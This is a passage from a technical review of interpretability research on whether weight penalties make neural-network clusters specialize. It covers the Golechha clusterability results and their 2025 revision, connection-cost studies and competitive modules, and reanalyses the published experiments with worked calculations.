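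Each frequency is a natural subtask, and Nanda and colleagues found that most neurons work at a single frequency. Each cluster in a penalized network could therefore handle its own frequencies without needing information from the others.

Golechha and colleagues obtained completely separate clusters on this task ($C=1$). They measured how strongly each frequency appears in the network's embeddings, found a pattern very similar to the one Nanda and colleagues had found, and concluded that the network had learned the same algorithm. But the embeddings only show which frequencies the network as a whole uses. The paper doesn't report which frequencies each cluster handles, so we can't tell from it whether the clusters specialize.

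The embeddings are also limited evidence for the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for this task. Nanda and colleagues had stronger evidence for their own network because they replaced parts of it with the corresponding formulas without hurting performance.

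A test by label would miss a division by frequency, because the scores above depend only on $a+b-c$ and removing a frequency harms all 113 answers equally. A better test would switch off one cluster and break the remaining scores down into frequencies. If the cluster specialized, some frequencies would vanish and the others would keep their full strength, whereas all of them would weaken if it held part of every frequency.

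The mathematics gives some reason to expect fragments. Consider a neuron that squares its input, as in a solution by Gromov that *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes. It might compute

$$h=\big(\cos(\omega a+\varphi)+\cos(\omega b+\psi)\big)^2.$$

Multiplying this out gives the useful term $\cos(\omega(a+b)+\varphi+\psi)$ and unwanted terms, such as one that depends on $a-b$. If each neuron contributes to the score of answer $c$ with weight $\cos(\omega c+\varphi+\psi)$, averaging over many neurons with different phases $\varphi$ and $\psi$ cancels the unwanted terms and leaves $\tfrac12\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$. A frequency therefore needs many neurons, but they can belong to different clusters with no weights between them, because the last step of the network adds up their contributions.

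The starting weights may scatter neurons with the same frequency across clusters. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proves that, within a neuron, the frequency with the largest initial strength and the best-aligned phase grows exponentially faster than the others. If each neuron in a penalized network settled independently on one of five equally common frequencies, a cluster of 32 neurons would lack a given frequency with probability $0.8^{32}$, or less than 0.1 percent, so almost every cluster would contain all five. But neurons in one cluster read the same part of the residual stream, which might draw them toward the same frequencies.

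### Separating a trained language model

Pythia-70m is a small language model with about 70 million weights. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned it, meaning that they continued training from its existing weights, and added the clusterability penalty. Two epochs were enough to separate the clusters almost completely:

| Clusters | Chance level | $C$ before | $C$ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
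| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

Except in the division into two, the blocks started at about chance level, so their boundaries didn't follow any structure visible in the weights. The penalty can therefore impose an arbitrary division even on a model that has already learned its task without one.

The separation is less complete than $C$ suggests. With four equal blocks, there are three times as many crossing weights as internal ones. At $C=0.966$, a typical crossing weight is about 11 percent as large as a typical internal weight. If the weights within each group were all the same size, about a quarter of the total absolute weight would still cross between clusters. That could be more than enough for the clusters to share information, as it was in the two-digit networks of Béna and Goodman. The scores also don't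 measure what the Pythia clusters do.

### What the GPT-2 count measures

GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with attention and an MLP. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text with a penalty on the MLPs' input weights. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy on the same text without the penalty. They then applied the ON test to four clusters, which they call modules. For each sample that the complete model had answered correctly, they left one module on at a time and counted the number of modules, $N$, that gave a wrong answer alone.

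The paper describes $N$ in two incompatible ways. The caption of the February chart treats it as the number of clusters a sample needs, so $N=1$ would mean that a single cluster handles the sample. That would look like specialization. According to the appendix, however, $N=1$ means that one module fails alone and the other three each succeed. The appendix explains how the group calculated the numbers, so its definition is the one to use. By this definition, different divisions of work should produce these counts:

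| Division of work | Modules that succeed alone | $N$ |
|---|---|---|
| One specialized module handles each sample | 1 | 3 |
| All four modules are copies | 4 | 0 |
| Each module holds a fragment, and none is enough alone | 0 | 4 |
| The rest of the model can answer without any module | 4 | 0 |

If the modules divided the samples among themselves, $N=3$ should be the most common count. In the penalized model, many samples had $N=1$, which is redundancy because three modules could each answer correctly alone. The chart starts at $N=1$, so it leaves out the clearest cases of redundancy, the samples that all four modules answer correctly.

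Samples with $N=1$ could still hide some structure if each module failed on a different kind of text. But the same pattern can also arise by chance. Suppose each module, when left on alone, fails on a random 30 percent of the samples, independently of the other modules:

| $N$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of samples | 24% | 41% | 26% | 8% | 1% |

Here $N=1$ is the most common count even though no module has a specialty. Golechha and colleagues also report that all four modules were similarly useful, but modules that failed at random would be too. Telling a division of work from chance would require sorting the failures by kind of text.

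The penalty did change how the model worked, making far fewer answers depend on a combination of modules. Each of the four modules failed on its own for about 30 percent of samples in the unpenalized model, compared with about 1 percent in the penalized one. The appendix says that these samples "rely on all 4 modules", which is too strong, because two modules together might have been enough.

There are two explanations for this, and neither involves a division of work. Each module may have learned its own version of what the MLP does, or the MLP may have become less important because other parts of the model took over its work. When only one module is on, attention and the other layers still operate, and the residual stream still carries information past the MLP. The appendix lists results for layers 2, 5, 6, 7 and 10, so most of the model apparently remained active in each test. A module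 that contributed nothing would then seem sufficient for every sample the rest of the model could answer without it.

Switching off all four modules at once would help decide between these explanations. If the penalized model still got nearly every sample right, the success of single modules would reveal little about the modules. If it failed often, the modules must contribute something that several of them can supply.

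The selection of samples may also exaggerate the difference. If each model was tested on the samples it answered correctly, and the penalized model was right mainly on easy ones, its answers would be harder to disrupt. Testing both models only on samples that both got right would remove this problem.

If the modules are redundant, that undermines one reason for wanting separate clusters. Golechha and colleagues hoped that modular training might help control harmful behavior in language models. But if any of three modules can support an ability, deleting one won't remove it. One would have to find and delete every copy, and the remaining layers might still compensate.

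### The July revision

The revised paper appeared on July 25, 2025, and Golechha and colleagues withdrew the 2024 paper the next day. In the withdrawal notice, they cited the incorrect interpretations and wrote that further experiments had shown that "the techniques did not scale well". They referred readers to the revised paper for corrected results. According to its abstract, the clustered models "do not exhibit more task specialization" but do form smaller circuits.

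The word "more" makes the claim a comparison with networks trained without the penalty. In the CIFAR-10 tests, some blocks of the unpenalized network also favored particular labels. The truck and ship preferences reported in 2024 may have been real, but they are no longer evidence of an effect of the penalty.

The revision also has new tests on chemistry questions. Golechha and colleagues sorted questions by meaning, at two levels, and compared modular and non-modular language models on the resulting groups. They also ran a chemistry test on Gemma-1B, a small Google language model, divided into four clusters. These experiments test whether a cluster handles a particular kind of input, so they could reveal a division that a test by label would miss.

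| Model and task | Evidence about the clusters | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | Accuracy by digit; smaller circuits | Unpenalized network, for circuit size |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy by label; smaller circuits | Unpenalized network, for both |
| One-layer transformer, modular addition | Frequencies in the embeddings | Published analysis of an ordinary transformer |
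| GPT-2 small, Wikipedia | Number of modules that fail alone | GPT-2 fine-tuned without the penalty |
| Pythia-70m | Clusterability score only | The same model before fine-tuning |
| Language models, chemistry | Effects on groups of similar questions | Non-modular model |

The evidence is uneven. The CIFAR-10 comparison directly undercuts the 2024 claim, and the chemistry tests also check for specialization by input type. The GPT-2 count shows that penalized modules depend less on one another, but it doesn't measure what each one specializes in. The modular-addition and Pythia results show that separation is possible, but not how the work is divided. Rossigneux and Haroun, who reran the penalty as a baseline in 2026, state the conclusion a little more cautiously, writing that the clusters don't "reliably" become more specialized.

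### Why smaller circuits don't imply specialization

The revision keeps the 2024 finding that unpenalized networks need larger circuits, by an average of 61.25 percent for CIFAR-10. Separating the clusters can produce this result regardless of what each cluster computes. A layer that connects 64 neurons to 64 others has 4,096 weights. Dividing both sides into four blocks of 16 leaves $16\times16=256$ weights inside each block, or 1,024 in total. The other 3,072 connect different blocks, and the penalty drives them toward zero. Suppose a label's circuit used 32 neurons on each side, eight from each block, with every possible connection between them. The undivided layer would contribute 1,024 weights to this circuit, while the separated layer would contribute only 256 with the same neurons.

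In each network, the penalty pushed 3,072 weights toward zero in the clustered layer alone, which is enough to account for the whole reduction in circuit size. In the CIFAR-10 network, no label's circuit contained more than about 1 percent of the 271,424 weights, or roughly 2,700. For any label, the circuit trained without the penalty was at most 90 percent larger than the one trained with it, so the two differed by at most about 1,290 weights. The same calculation for the MNIST network, which has 54,912 weights, gives a difference of at most about 780. The circuits may also have shrunk in other layers, but that isn't needed to explain the published percentages.

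Redundancy could also make circuits smaller. If all four clusters were complete copies of one another, the pruning algorithm could delete three and keep one. Each label's circuit would then need only a quarter of the separated layer, and all ten circuits could use the same quarter.

A useful control would be a network with the same number of connections but no clusters. One could choose 1,024 of the 4,096 connections at random, set the others to zero throughout training, and measure the circuit for each label. If these circuits were as small as those of the penalized network, the reduced number of connections would be enough to explain the result, regardless of their arrangement in blocks.

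The February paper also gives two theoretical arguments that modularity simplifies a network. One concerns the regions of input space in which the network is linear, which depend on which neurons are on. Golechha and colleagues add the counts for the separate blocks and conclude that a modular layer has far fewer regions, but the counts should be multiplied because every block operates on every input. Four blocks of 16 neurons can have up to $(2^{16})^4=2^{64}$ on/off patterns, the same maximum as an undivided layer of 64 neurons.

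Their other argument concerns the number of nearly perpendicular directions that a layer can use to represent different features. They again add up the capacities of the blocks, as if every feature had to lie within one block. The next layer can take input from all the blocks together, so a feature can extend over several of them. Even if a modular layer had less capacity, that wouldn't determine whether its clusters divided the work, copied it or split it into fragments.

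The smaller circuits can still be useful, because a researcher tracing how a network recognizes trucks has fewer connections to examine. Golechha and colleagues make the same point about the modular-addition network. With four fully separate clusters, the researcher can ignore three quarters of the connections in a layer. But the remaining connections might perform an arbitrary part of the computation, and understanding one cluster might reveal little about what the whole network does.

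### How far the negative result reaches

The result is good evidence against the 2024 interpretation and against expecting this penalty alone to produce label specialists. It covers very high clusterability scores and several architectures, from tiny image classifiers to language models with around a billion weights. The images had ordinary labels, and the group originally thought its clusters had divided along such labels.

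It is weaker evidence that penalized clusters have no particular jobs. An unpenalized network may also divide its work unevenly, so "no more specialized" could mean that both networks are equally specialized. Showing that they are equally specialized would also take several training runs of each kind of network, because label preferences vary between runs.

The chemistry tests measure specialization within a narrow range of inputs. The dataset has almost 63 million questions on topics such as alkenes, oxidation states and reaction rates. All of them require the model to read a question and know some chemistry, so a cluster that handled scientific vocabulary would probably affect every group of questions. If another cluster specialized in fiction or computer code, these questions would be unlikely to reveal it. Testing the same clusters on chemistry, fiction and code would cover much broader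 divisions, which a model might learn more easily.

Most of these experiments also fixed the blocks in advance, so the clusters couldn't follow a division that the network had begun to learn. The eigenvalue penalty of Filan and colleagues lets the boundaries move, but nobody has run these functional tests with it. In the language models, the residual stream and attention still connected all the clusters, so separating the MLP weights didn't create separate paths from the input to the answer.

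Cluster size may also matter. In Béna and Goodman's networks, when both modules received both digits, specialization appeared mainly when one module became too small to do everything. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP, so each of four equal clusters would have 768. That may be enough to duplicate whatever the MLP contributes to many predictions. Repeating the GPT-2 test with more and smaller clusters, while keeping $C$ constant, would test whether the clusters duplicated work because they were large enough to do so.

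## Which tasks lead penalized networks to form meaningful parts

Most of the tasks Golechha and colleagues used to test their clusters don't divide into obvious parts. Other researchers have penalized connections or shared information in networks trained on tasks with known parts, and those networks often divided into matching parts. Their penalties depend on the length or number of connections, the size of all weights, or the activity of two groups of neurons, not on the clusterability score $C$, so the comparison with $C$ is indirect.

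### A connection cost in evolved networks

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, asked why so many biological networks are modular. They evolved small networks instead of training them with a loss. Their algorithm started from random networks, copied the better ones more often, made random changes to the copies and repeated this for 25,000 generations. In one condition, it selected networks only for accuracy. In the other, it also favored networks with a low summed squared length of all connections, but applied this criterion only a quarter of the time.

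The main task uses an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Each half may contain an "object", which is one of a set of patterns, and the network has to detect whether both halves contain one. The natural solution is to check each half separately and then combine the results. Clune and colleagues ran each condition 50 times.

| Result | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
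|---|---|---|
| Modularity $Q$ | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different clusters | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with neurons that answer both half-questions perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |

The third row is the best evidence of specialization. Selection never rewarded the two intermediate answers, yet in 39 percent of runs with a connection cost, one neuron gave exactly the left answer and another exactly the right one. The second row is weaker evidence because it only shows where the inputs attach.

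Clune and colleagues also changed the task from "both halves" to "either half", which left the question about each half unchanged. Networks that had evolved with a penalty on connections adapted in 3 generations, and the others in 65. This difference would be expected if the penalized networks could change how they combined the two answers without disturbing the two detectors, but they also had fewer connections to adjust.

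The task alone didn't produce the division, since no run without the connection cost separated the two sides. Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of cost and modularity, and found networks with perfect accuracy at every level of modularity. Selecting for accuracy alone therefore wouldn't favor divided networks, but the lowest-cost perfect networks were divided. Physical distance wasn't essential, since a cost on the number of connections gave similar results, as did shuffling the pixels' positions.

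They also tried a task without parts, in which the network had to detect whether any four pixels were on. The penalty raised $Q$ there too, though less than on the two-sided task. Some of the increase in $Q$ is therefore unrelated to how the task divides, and a network can become more modular even when its modules have nothing to specialize in.

On two logic problems built from "exclusive or" operations (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), networks with a connection cost formed separate modules for the subproblems in nearly every run, while networks without the cost almost never did. *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* (2016) extends the method to problems in which one logic operation feeds the next. The connection cost again made the networks more modular, and their functions followed the problem's nested structure more closely.

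### Formulas with independent, shared and nested parts

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, added a connection cost to ordinary training, under the name brain-inspired modular training. They give every neuron a position. Each layer is a row of length $A$, and neighboring rows lie a distance $y_*$ apart. The penalty on the weights is

$$P(W)=\sum_{\text{connections}} d\,|w|,\qquad d=|x-x'|+y_*,$$

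where $x$ and $x'$ are the positions of the two neurons along their rows. In the formula experiments $A$ was 2 and $y_*$ was 0.1, so a connection between neurons directly above one another cost 0.1 per unit of weight, and one between opposite ends of the rows about 2.1. Neurons that exchange a lot of information are cheaper to run side by side. Clusters can thus form as neighborhoods, without anyone drawing their boundaries in advance. With $A=0$ every connection has the same length and the penalty becomes ordinary L1 regularization.

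Gradual training can leave a useful neuron stuck at the wrong end of its layer, because weakening its long connections would reduce accuracy before short ones could replace them. Every 200 steps, the algorithm therefore takes the neurons with the largest total weight and swaps each with whichever neuron in its layer lowers the penalty most. Swapped neurons keep all their connections, so the network still computes the same function.

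Liu and colleagues tested three kinds of formula. In the first, the outputs were $x_2^2+\sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1+x_3)^3$, which share no inputs, and the network split into two unconnected modules, one for each output. In the second, the outputs were $x_1^2$, $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2$, and one hidden layer kept only three active neurons, which corresponded to the three squares. The third formula, $\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2+(x_3-x_4)^2}$, requires an intermediate result, and one layer kept a single active neuron whose activity closely followed the expression under the root.

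| Task | $Q$, no penalty | $Q$, L1 | $Q$, distance penalty and swaps | Error relative to L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent formulas | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.9 times |
| Shared squares | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 6.7 times |
| Nested formula | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 7.2 times |

The last column divides the error under the distance penalty by the error under L1 alone. The distance penalty did not increase the error for the independent formulas. For the other two, it multiplied the error about sevenfold, though the error stayed small. Three formulas of unequal difficulty can't establish a rule, but one would expect this pattern if a network can separate the parts of a task without added error only when those parts are independent.

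The $Q$ values are less informative. L1 alone accounts for about four fifths of the increase in $Q$ on the independent formulas, because sparse networks form clusters easily. The formula results are persuasive because the surviving neurons match quantities one can write down.

A removal test can miss a clean division of work when outputs share squares. Removing the neuron for $x_3^2$ would spoil only the third output, removing the one for $x_2^2$ would spoil two, and removing the one for $x_1^2$ would spoil all three. There would be no double dissociation between outputs, even though each neuron computes exactly one square. Another problem, with outputs $x_1x_4+x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_4-x_2x_3$, also produced two parallel modules. Both outputs need both products, so each module presumably computed one product.

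Liu and colleagues did run an OFF test on the network trained for addition modulo 59, which contained three modules. Accuracy fell from 100 percent to 15, 29 or 34 percent, depending on which module they removed, so the modules were not copies. The drops fit better with each module contributing partial evidence to a sum, as the frequencies do in the solution that Nanda and colleagues described, than with majority voting, to which Liu and colleagues compare the arrangement. If each module could produce the answer by itself, the two left after a removal would still agree. In the embeddings, the numbers lay on a circle for two of the modules and on a bow-tie shape for the third. Each circle could be a separate subtask, but the OFF test can't show this because it measured only accuracy.

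Liu and colleagues also found that different random starting weights gave different arrangements of modules, usually with an odd number of modules. Even adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights noticeably changed the later layers.

On MNIST digits, the same method raised $Q$ from 0.07 without a penalty to only 0.24, while accuracy fell from 98.5 to 98.2 percent. Networks of different shapes aren't strictly comparable on $Q$, but this is less than half of what the method reached on the independent formulas. Liu and colleagues kept the pixels in their places, so the penalty favored hidden neurons that each responded to one region of the image rather than to particular digits. They let the ten output neurons move, and those for 1 and 7 ended up side by side. They suggest this happened because the two digits look alike. If so, the network was grouping labels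 by shared features.

### Many tasks in one network

*Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) applied the distance penalty and swaps to a recurrent network with 400 hidden neurons on a square grid. The network learned 20 tasks modeled on experiments with rodents and monkeys, and an extra input indicated which task to perform. The tasks combine a small set of computations in different ways, so the efficient solution is to learn each computation once and reuse it.

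The researchers measured how much each neuron's activity varied during each task and grouped neurons with similar profiles into functional clusters. They then measured how compact the clusters were and counted how many of the roughly 100 important neurons were isolated, meaning that none of their eight neighbors on the grid belonged to the same cluster. As a control, they shuffled the positions of the important neurons 10,000 times. On both measures, the network trained with the distance penalty fell far outside the range of the shuffled results, while networks trained with L1 or no penalty fell within it. A harder set of 84 tasks gave similar results.

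Yang and colleagues, who introduced the 20 tasks in 2019, had already found functional clusters in recurrent networks without any wiring cost. The penalty added a spatial arrangement, placing neurons with similar functions next to each other with mostly local connections between them. The comparison with L1 is weaker than it looks, because without a distance cost a neuron's position on the grid is arbitrary and can match its function only by luck. A fairer test would search each network's connections for clusters, regardless of the neurons' positions. The clusters were also identified from activity alone, without removing any neurons, so we don't know whether the tasks a cluster responds to are the ones that would fail without it.

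### Function before structure

A wiring cost changes the connections and leaves the activity to follow. Tomoda and colleagues started from the other end, penalizing the information shared between the activity of two fixed halves of a network, and they recorded when each kind of separation appeared. In the task of remembering two on/off states, the modularity of the activity rose steeply within the first 300 of 1,000 training steps, while the modularity of the weights grew more gradually. The task of separating two mixed signals showed the same order. (The curves for the memory task cover only the 10 runs out of 20 that developed a clear structure.)

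They conclude that functional specialization probably drives the reorganization of the weights. The order in which the two changes appeared is weak support by itself, because the penalty acts directly on activity and the weights only have to change enough to satisfy it. A clusterability penalty acts on the weights first, and in the networks of Golechha and colleagues it seems to have reorganized the weights without producing functional specialization.

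The two tasks also differ in their inputs. In the memory task, each state has its own input channels and its own output. In the other task, the two signals arrive already added together and only the outputs are separate. The output weights of the two halves favored different outputs by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the memory task, but by only 0.17 in the mixed-signal task (0.02 without the penalty). Separate inputs may well have made the division easier. But the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because the networks also used different kinds of neurons and each mixed signal had three components that the halves didn't always sort cleanly.

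### Shared early layers and specialized late ones

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues studied a network that received two binary sequences, $a$ and $b$, together and had to output $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$ in five separate blocks. The network had three hidden layers of 300 neurons and an L1 penalty on its weights that did not depend on neuron positions or clusters.

They set each weight to zero in turn and measured how much the output for each of the five rules changed. If $p_r$ is the share of a weight's importance that belongs to rule $r$, its specialization is

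$$z=\frac{\sum_r p_r^2-\tfrac15}{1-\tfrac15}.$$

A weight scores 0 if it matters equally to all five rules, 0.375 if it matters equally to just two, and 1 if it matters to only one. Without a penalty, the median scores, averaged over the important weights, were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 for the weights entering the first, second and third hidden layers. With a strong penalty, the third layer reached 0.88, while the first stayed comparatively unspecialized. An L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without driving them to zero, had a much weaker effect on the later layers.

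Shi and colleagues then ran a version of the ON test. For each rule, they kept only the weights that mattered most to it and switched off the rest. The strongly penalized networks stayed close to full accuracy on the chosen rule and did worse on the others. The researchers also connected these groups of weights in new ways. To compute $a(a+b)$, they either fed $a$ and the output of the addition group into the multiplication group or added the outputs for $a^2$ and $ab$. At the two strongest penalties tested, both methods matched or exceeded the complete network's accuracy on that rule. Few tests of specialization require groups to work on inputs from other groups, as this one did.

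However, Shi and colleagues selected the weights for their importance to known rules, and groups for different rules can overlap and connect to each other, so they are not clusters in the sense used for $C$. The result shows that a network with a shared input can develop specialized late layers, but not that dividing the network by its connections would recover the groups.

Their theoretical analysis suggests why the early layers stay shared. A sparsity penalty can isolate the weights a rule needs if the corresponding features are easy to tell apart, but strongly correlated features make the selection of weights unstable. Early layers process inputs common to all rules, and the network may need several processing steps to separate the features that matter to each rule.

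### Modules that share their inputs

The evidence so far comes from experiments on particular tasks. In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) worked out for a family of datasets whether modules that a designer built into a network will specialize. They could calculate the entire course of training because they assumed linear neurons (which only add up their inputs), small random starting weights, a squared error and very small training steps on the whole dataset.

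The inputs in their datasets describe each of eight objects by three yes/no features, such as size, shape and color, and by an identity input that is on only for that object. The outputs likewise include some of the features and a unique output for each object. A network can therefore produce the feature outputs from either the feature inputs or memorized identities, but only the first method works for objects it has never seen. A module counts as specialized if it learns to map feature inputs to feature outputs in isolation from everything else.

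A network that learns the feature mapping separately needs fewer examples. Learning the complete task takes all eight objects, but three independent examples determine the feature mapping. Of the 70 ways to choose four objects, 64 include three independent ones, so a random half of the dataset is enough to determine the mapping 91 percent of the time.

| Hidden neurons | Inputs to each module | Outputs of each module | Feature mapping learned in isolation |
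|---|---|---|---|
| One shared group | All | All | No |
| Two separate modules | All | Its own | No, but less mixing |
| Two separate modules | Its own | Its own | Yes |

This holds for every dataset in the family. An object's identity is correlated with its features, and training picks up broad correlations between inputs and outputs, so a module that receives both identity and features learns to use both. The middle row is the one to compare with a clusterability penalty. Its two hidden modules have no connections between them, but under these assumptions separating hidden neurons is not enough to isolate the feature mapping, because both modules receive the same inputs.

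Jarvis and colleagues also tested a nonlinear convolutional network on images of three digits in a row. It had to name each digit (30 outputs) and the whole number (1,000 outputs). One version shared its layers, while the other used two streams with half as many filters each, one for each kind of output. Over ten runs, only the split network learned to name the digits with almost no error on new images, even though both streams saw the whole image. The split network did better than the middle row of the table would suggest, possibly because an image has no input that directly encodes the whole number. However, the designers assigned each stream its outputs, which a clusterability penalty on the hidden layers does not do.

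### When mixing two sources saves energy

Single neurons sometimes come to represent one thing each, even in networks with no built-in modules. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) derived an exact condition for this in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*. They call the quantities that vary across a dataset its sources. In their model, each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the sources plus a constant and can't be negative. There are more neurons than sources, and a linear readout must recover every source exactly. Of the networks that meet these requirements, they consider the one with the least energy, defined as the average squared activity plus a multiple of the squared weights.

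Let $\bar s_j$ be source $j$ minus its average, with the sign chosen so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. In the optimal network each neuron represents at most one source if and only if

$$\Big(\min_i\sum_j w_j\bar s_j^{(i)}\Big)^2+\sum_{j\neq j'}w_jw_{j'}\langle\bar s_j\bar s_{j'}\rangle>\sum_j\Big(w_j\min_i\bar s_j^{(i)}\Big)^2$$

for every set of weights $w$ that combines at least two sources. Here $i$ runs over the data points and the angle brackets denote averages. The first term is the square of the constant that a mixed neuron needs to keep its activity from going negative. The right-hand side adds up the squared constants that separate neurons would need, and the middle term adjusts for correlation between the sources.

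The condition holds for the first of two small datasets and fails for the second. Each has two sources that range from −1 to 1 and four equally likely points. In the first, the points are the corners of a square: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). In the second, they form a cross: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The sources are uncorrelated in both, so the middle term vanishes. With $w=(1,1)$, the lowest sum for the square is −2, and $(-2)^2=4>2$. The condition also holds for every other $w$ with two nonzero weights, because $(|w_1|+|w_2|)^2$ then exceeds $w_1^2+w_2^2$. For the cross, the lowest sum with $w=(1,1)$ is −1, and $(-1)^2=1<2$, so the condition fails.

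One can check this by comparing two encodings of the points. In the first, separate neurons compute $s_1+1$ and $s_2+1$. In the second, mixed neurons compute $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2+c$ and $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2+c$, where $c$ is the smallest constant that avoids negative activity ($\sqrt2$ for the square and $1/\sqrt2$ for the cross). The squared weights add up to the same total in both encodings, so the comparison depends only on the activity.

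| Dataset | Average squared activity, separate neurons | Average squared activity, mixed neurons | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 4 | 6 | Separate |
| Cross | 3 | 2 | Mixed |

In the square, both sources can be at their lowest together, so a neuron that mixes them needs a large constant. In the cross they never are, and mixing saves energy. Whether sources separate depends mostly on which extreme combinations occur, and correlated sources can still separate as long as all the corners are present.

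The trend also appeared in nonlinear networks. Dorrell and colleagues gave a network images with a single lit pixel, and it had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. Hidden neurons specialized in either region or position only when there were penalties on activity and weights. Removing the extreme combinations of region and position from the data made the neurons mix the two, but removing the diagonal did not. This may help explain why the modules in Béna and Goodman's two-digit experiment stopped specializing when the digits were usually equal, since most of the extreme combinations were then rare.

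The theory is about single neurons, not clusters. Neurons that represent one source could still be densely connected to neurons that represent another. The theory also assumes that the network has to output the sources, whereas a classifier only has to output a label.

### Why image labels may be harder to divide

Networks divided most clearly when subtasks had separate inputs and outputs, as in the independent formulas. When outputs share features, as with the sums of squares, the network can still form meaningful parts, but these correspond to the features, so a test by output shows them less clearly. When subtasks share an input, specialization may appear only in the later layers.

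In ordinary image classification, the labels are predicted from a common input and share many features. This may explain why the CIFAR-10 clusters of Golechha and colleagues were no more specialized by label than blocks of an ordinary network, but none of these studies tested this explanation.

Suppose a classifier recognizes ten labels from ten features, each label depends on four features, and each feature serves four labels. If we assign five labels at random to each of two clusters, the chance that a given feature's four labels all land in the same cluster is $10/210$, or about 5 percent. Nearly every feature would therefore need a copy in each cluster, for a total of about 19.5 copies instead of 10. If we instead give each cluster five features, no duplicates are needed, and the final layer can combine the features from both clusters. The penalty allows both divisions, but dividing by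 feature needs about half as many neurons, and tests by label would show little of this specialization.

If labels share many features, dividing them into broad families would require less duplication between clusters. For example, if trucks and cars share wheels while deer and horses share legs and fur, a vehicle cluster and an animal cluster would duplicate fewer features than clusters for two random sets of labels. Scoring the tests by such families, chosen before looking at the results, could reveal this kind of division.

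The energy costs in the theory of Dorrell and colleagues wouldn't favor neurons that each respond to a single label either. In CIFAR-10 each label applies to a tenth of the images, and no image has two labels. A neuron with activity 1 for trucks and ships and 0 for everything else has an average squared activity of 0.2. Two neurons, one for each label, average 0.1 each, so their total is the same.

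The size of the clusters, the fixed blocks or memorized training images could also explain the result. Training the same small classifier, with the same penalty, to label each of two photographs shown side by side could help distinguish these explanations. If the clusters then specialized by photograph, the structure of the original task would probably be the reason they hadn't specialized before. If they still held copies or fragments, shared features would be a less plausible explanation than the penalty itself or the size of the clusters.

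## 2026: making clusters compete for inputs

If another training method can get clusters to divide image labels, the labels can't be the only obstacle to specialization. In August 2026, Rossigneux and Haroun trained a larger version of the classifier in which Golechha and colleagues had found no extra specialization. They made blocks of neurons, which they call sparse competitive modules, compete for each image. For comparison, they also trained networks with the clusterability penalty.

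### One block per image

The method starts from the same arbitrary division as the 2025 penalty, with a hidden layer cut into $K$ equal blocks of neighboring neurons. For each image, the network computes the energy of every block, which is the square root of the sum of its neurons' squared outputs. A softmax turns the energies $E_k$ into shares that add up to 1:

$$q_k=\frac{e^{E_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{E_j/\tau}}.$$

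With the temperature $\tau$ at 1, as in the experiments, energies of 6, 4, 3 and 3 become shares of 81, 11, 4 and 4 percent. The network keeps the outputs of the block with the largest share and sets the other blocks' outputs to zero, during training and afterwards, so the task loss adjusts only the chosen block in that layer for that image.

A mixture of experts is a network with many parallel parts ("experts") and a router, a small trained component that picks which experts process each input. Choosing by activity replaces the router. *Autonomy-of-Experts Models* (2025) had already selected experts in a language model by the size of their activations.

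Two entropy terms shape the choice. The entropy $H(q)=-\sum_k q_k\ln q_k$ is 0 if one block has the entire share and $\ln K$ if all blocks have equal shares. For a batch of $B$ images with average shares $\bar q$, the added loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{route}}=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}H(q(x_i))-H(\bar q),$$

which Rossigneux and Haroun multiply by 0.1 and add to the task loss. The first term rewards a confident choice for each image, and the second rewards even use of the blocks over the batch. With four blocks, the extreme cases are:

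| Behavior | Entropy per image | Entropy of average use | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image splits evenly over the blocks | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 |
| Every image picks block 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every image picks one block, and all four are used equally | 0 | 1.386 | −1.386 |

Without the second term, the network could do no better than the middle row, in which three quarters of the layer is unused. Training also tends toward this outcome by itself, because a block that responds slightly more strongly wins more images, learns from them and then wins still more. *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (2022) describes the same self-reinforcing imbalance between experts.

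Neither term uses the labels, which enter only through the ordinary classification loss.

### Measuring the link between blocks and classes

Rossigneux and Haroun measure specialization by the mutual information between an image's class $C$ and its chosen block $Z$:

$$I(C;Z)=\sum_{c,k}p(c,k)\ln\frac{p(c,k)}{p(c)\,p(k)}.$$

This is how much knowing the class reduces uncertainty about the block. Suppose there are four equally used blocks. If every class spreads its images evenly over them, then $p(c,k)=p(c)p(k)$, so every logarithm is zero and so is the sum. If all images of a given class use a single block, then $p(c,k)$ is $p(c)$ for that block and 0 for the others. Each class then contributes $p(c)\ln\frac{1}{1/4}$, for a total of $\ln 4=1.386$.

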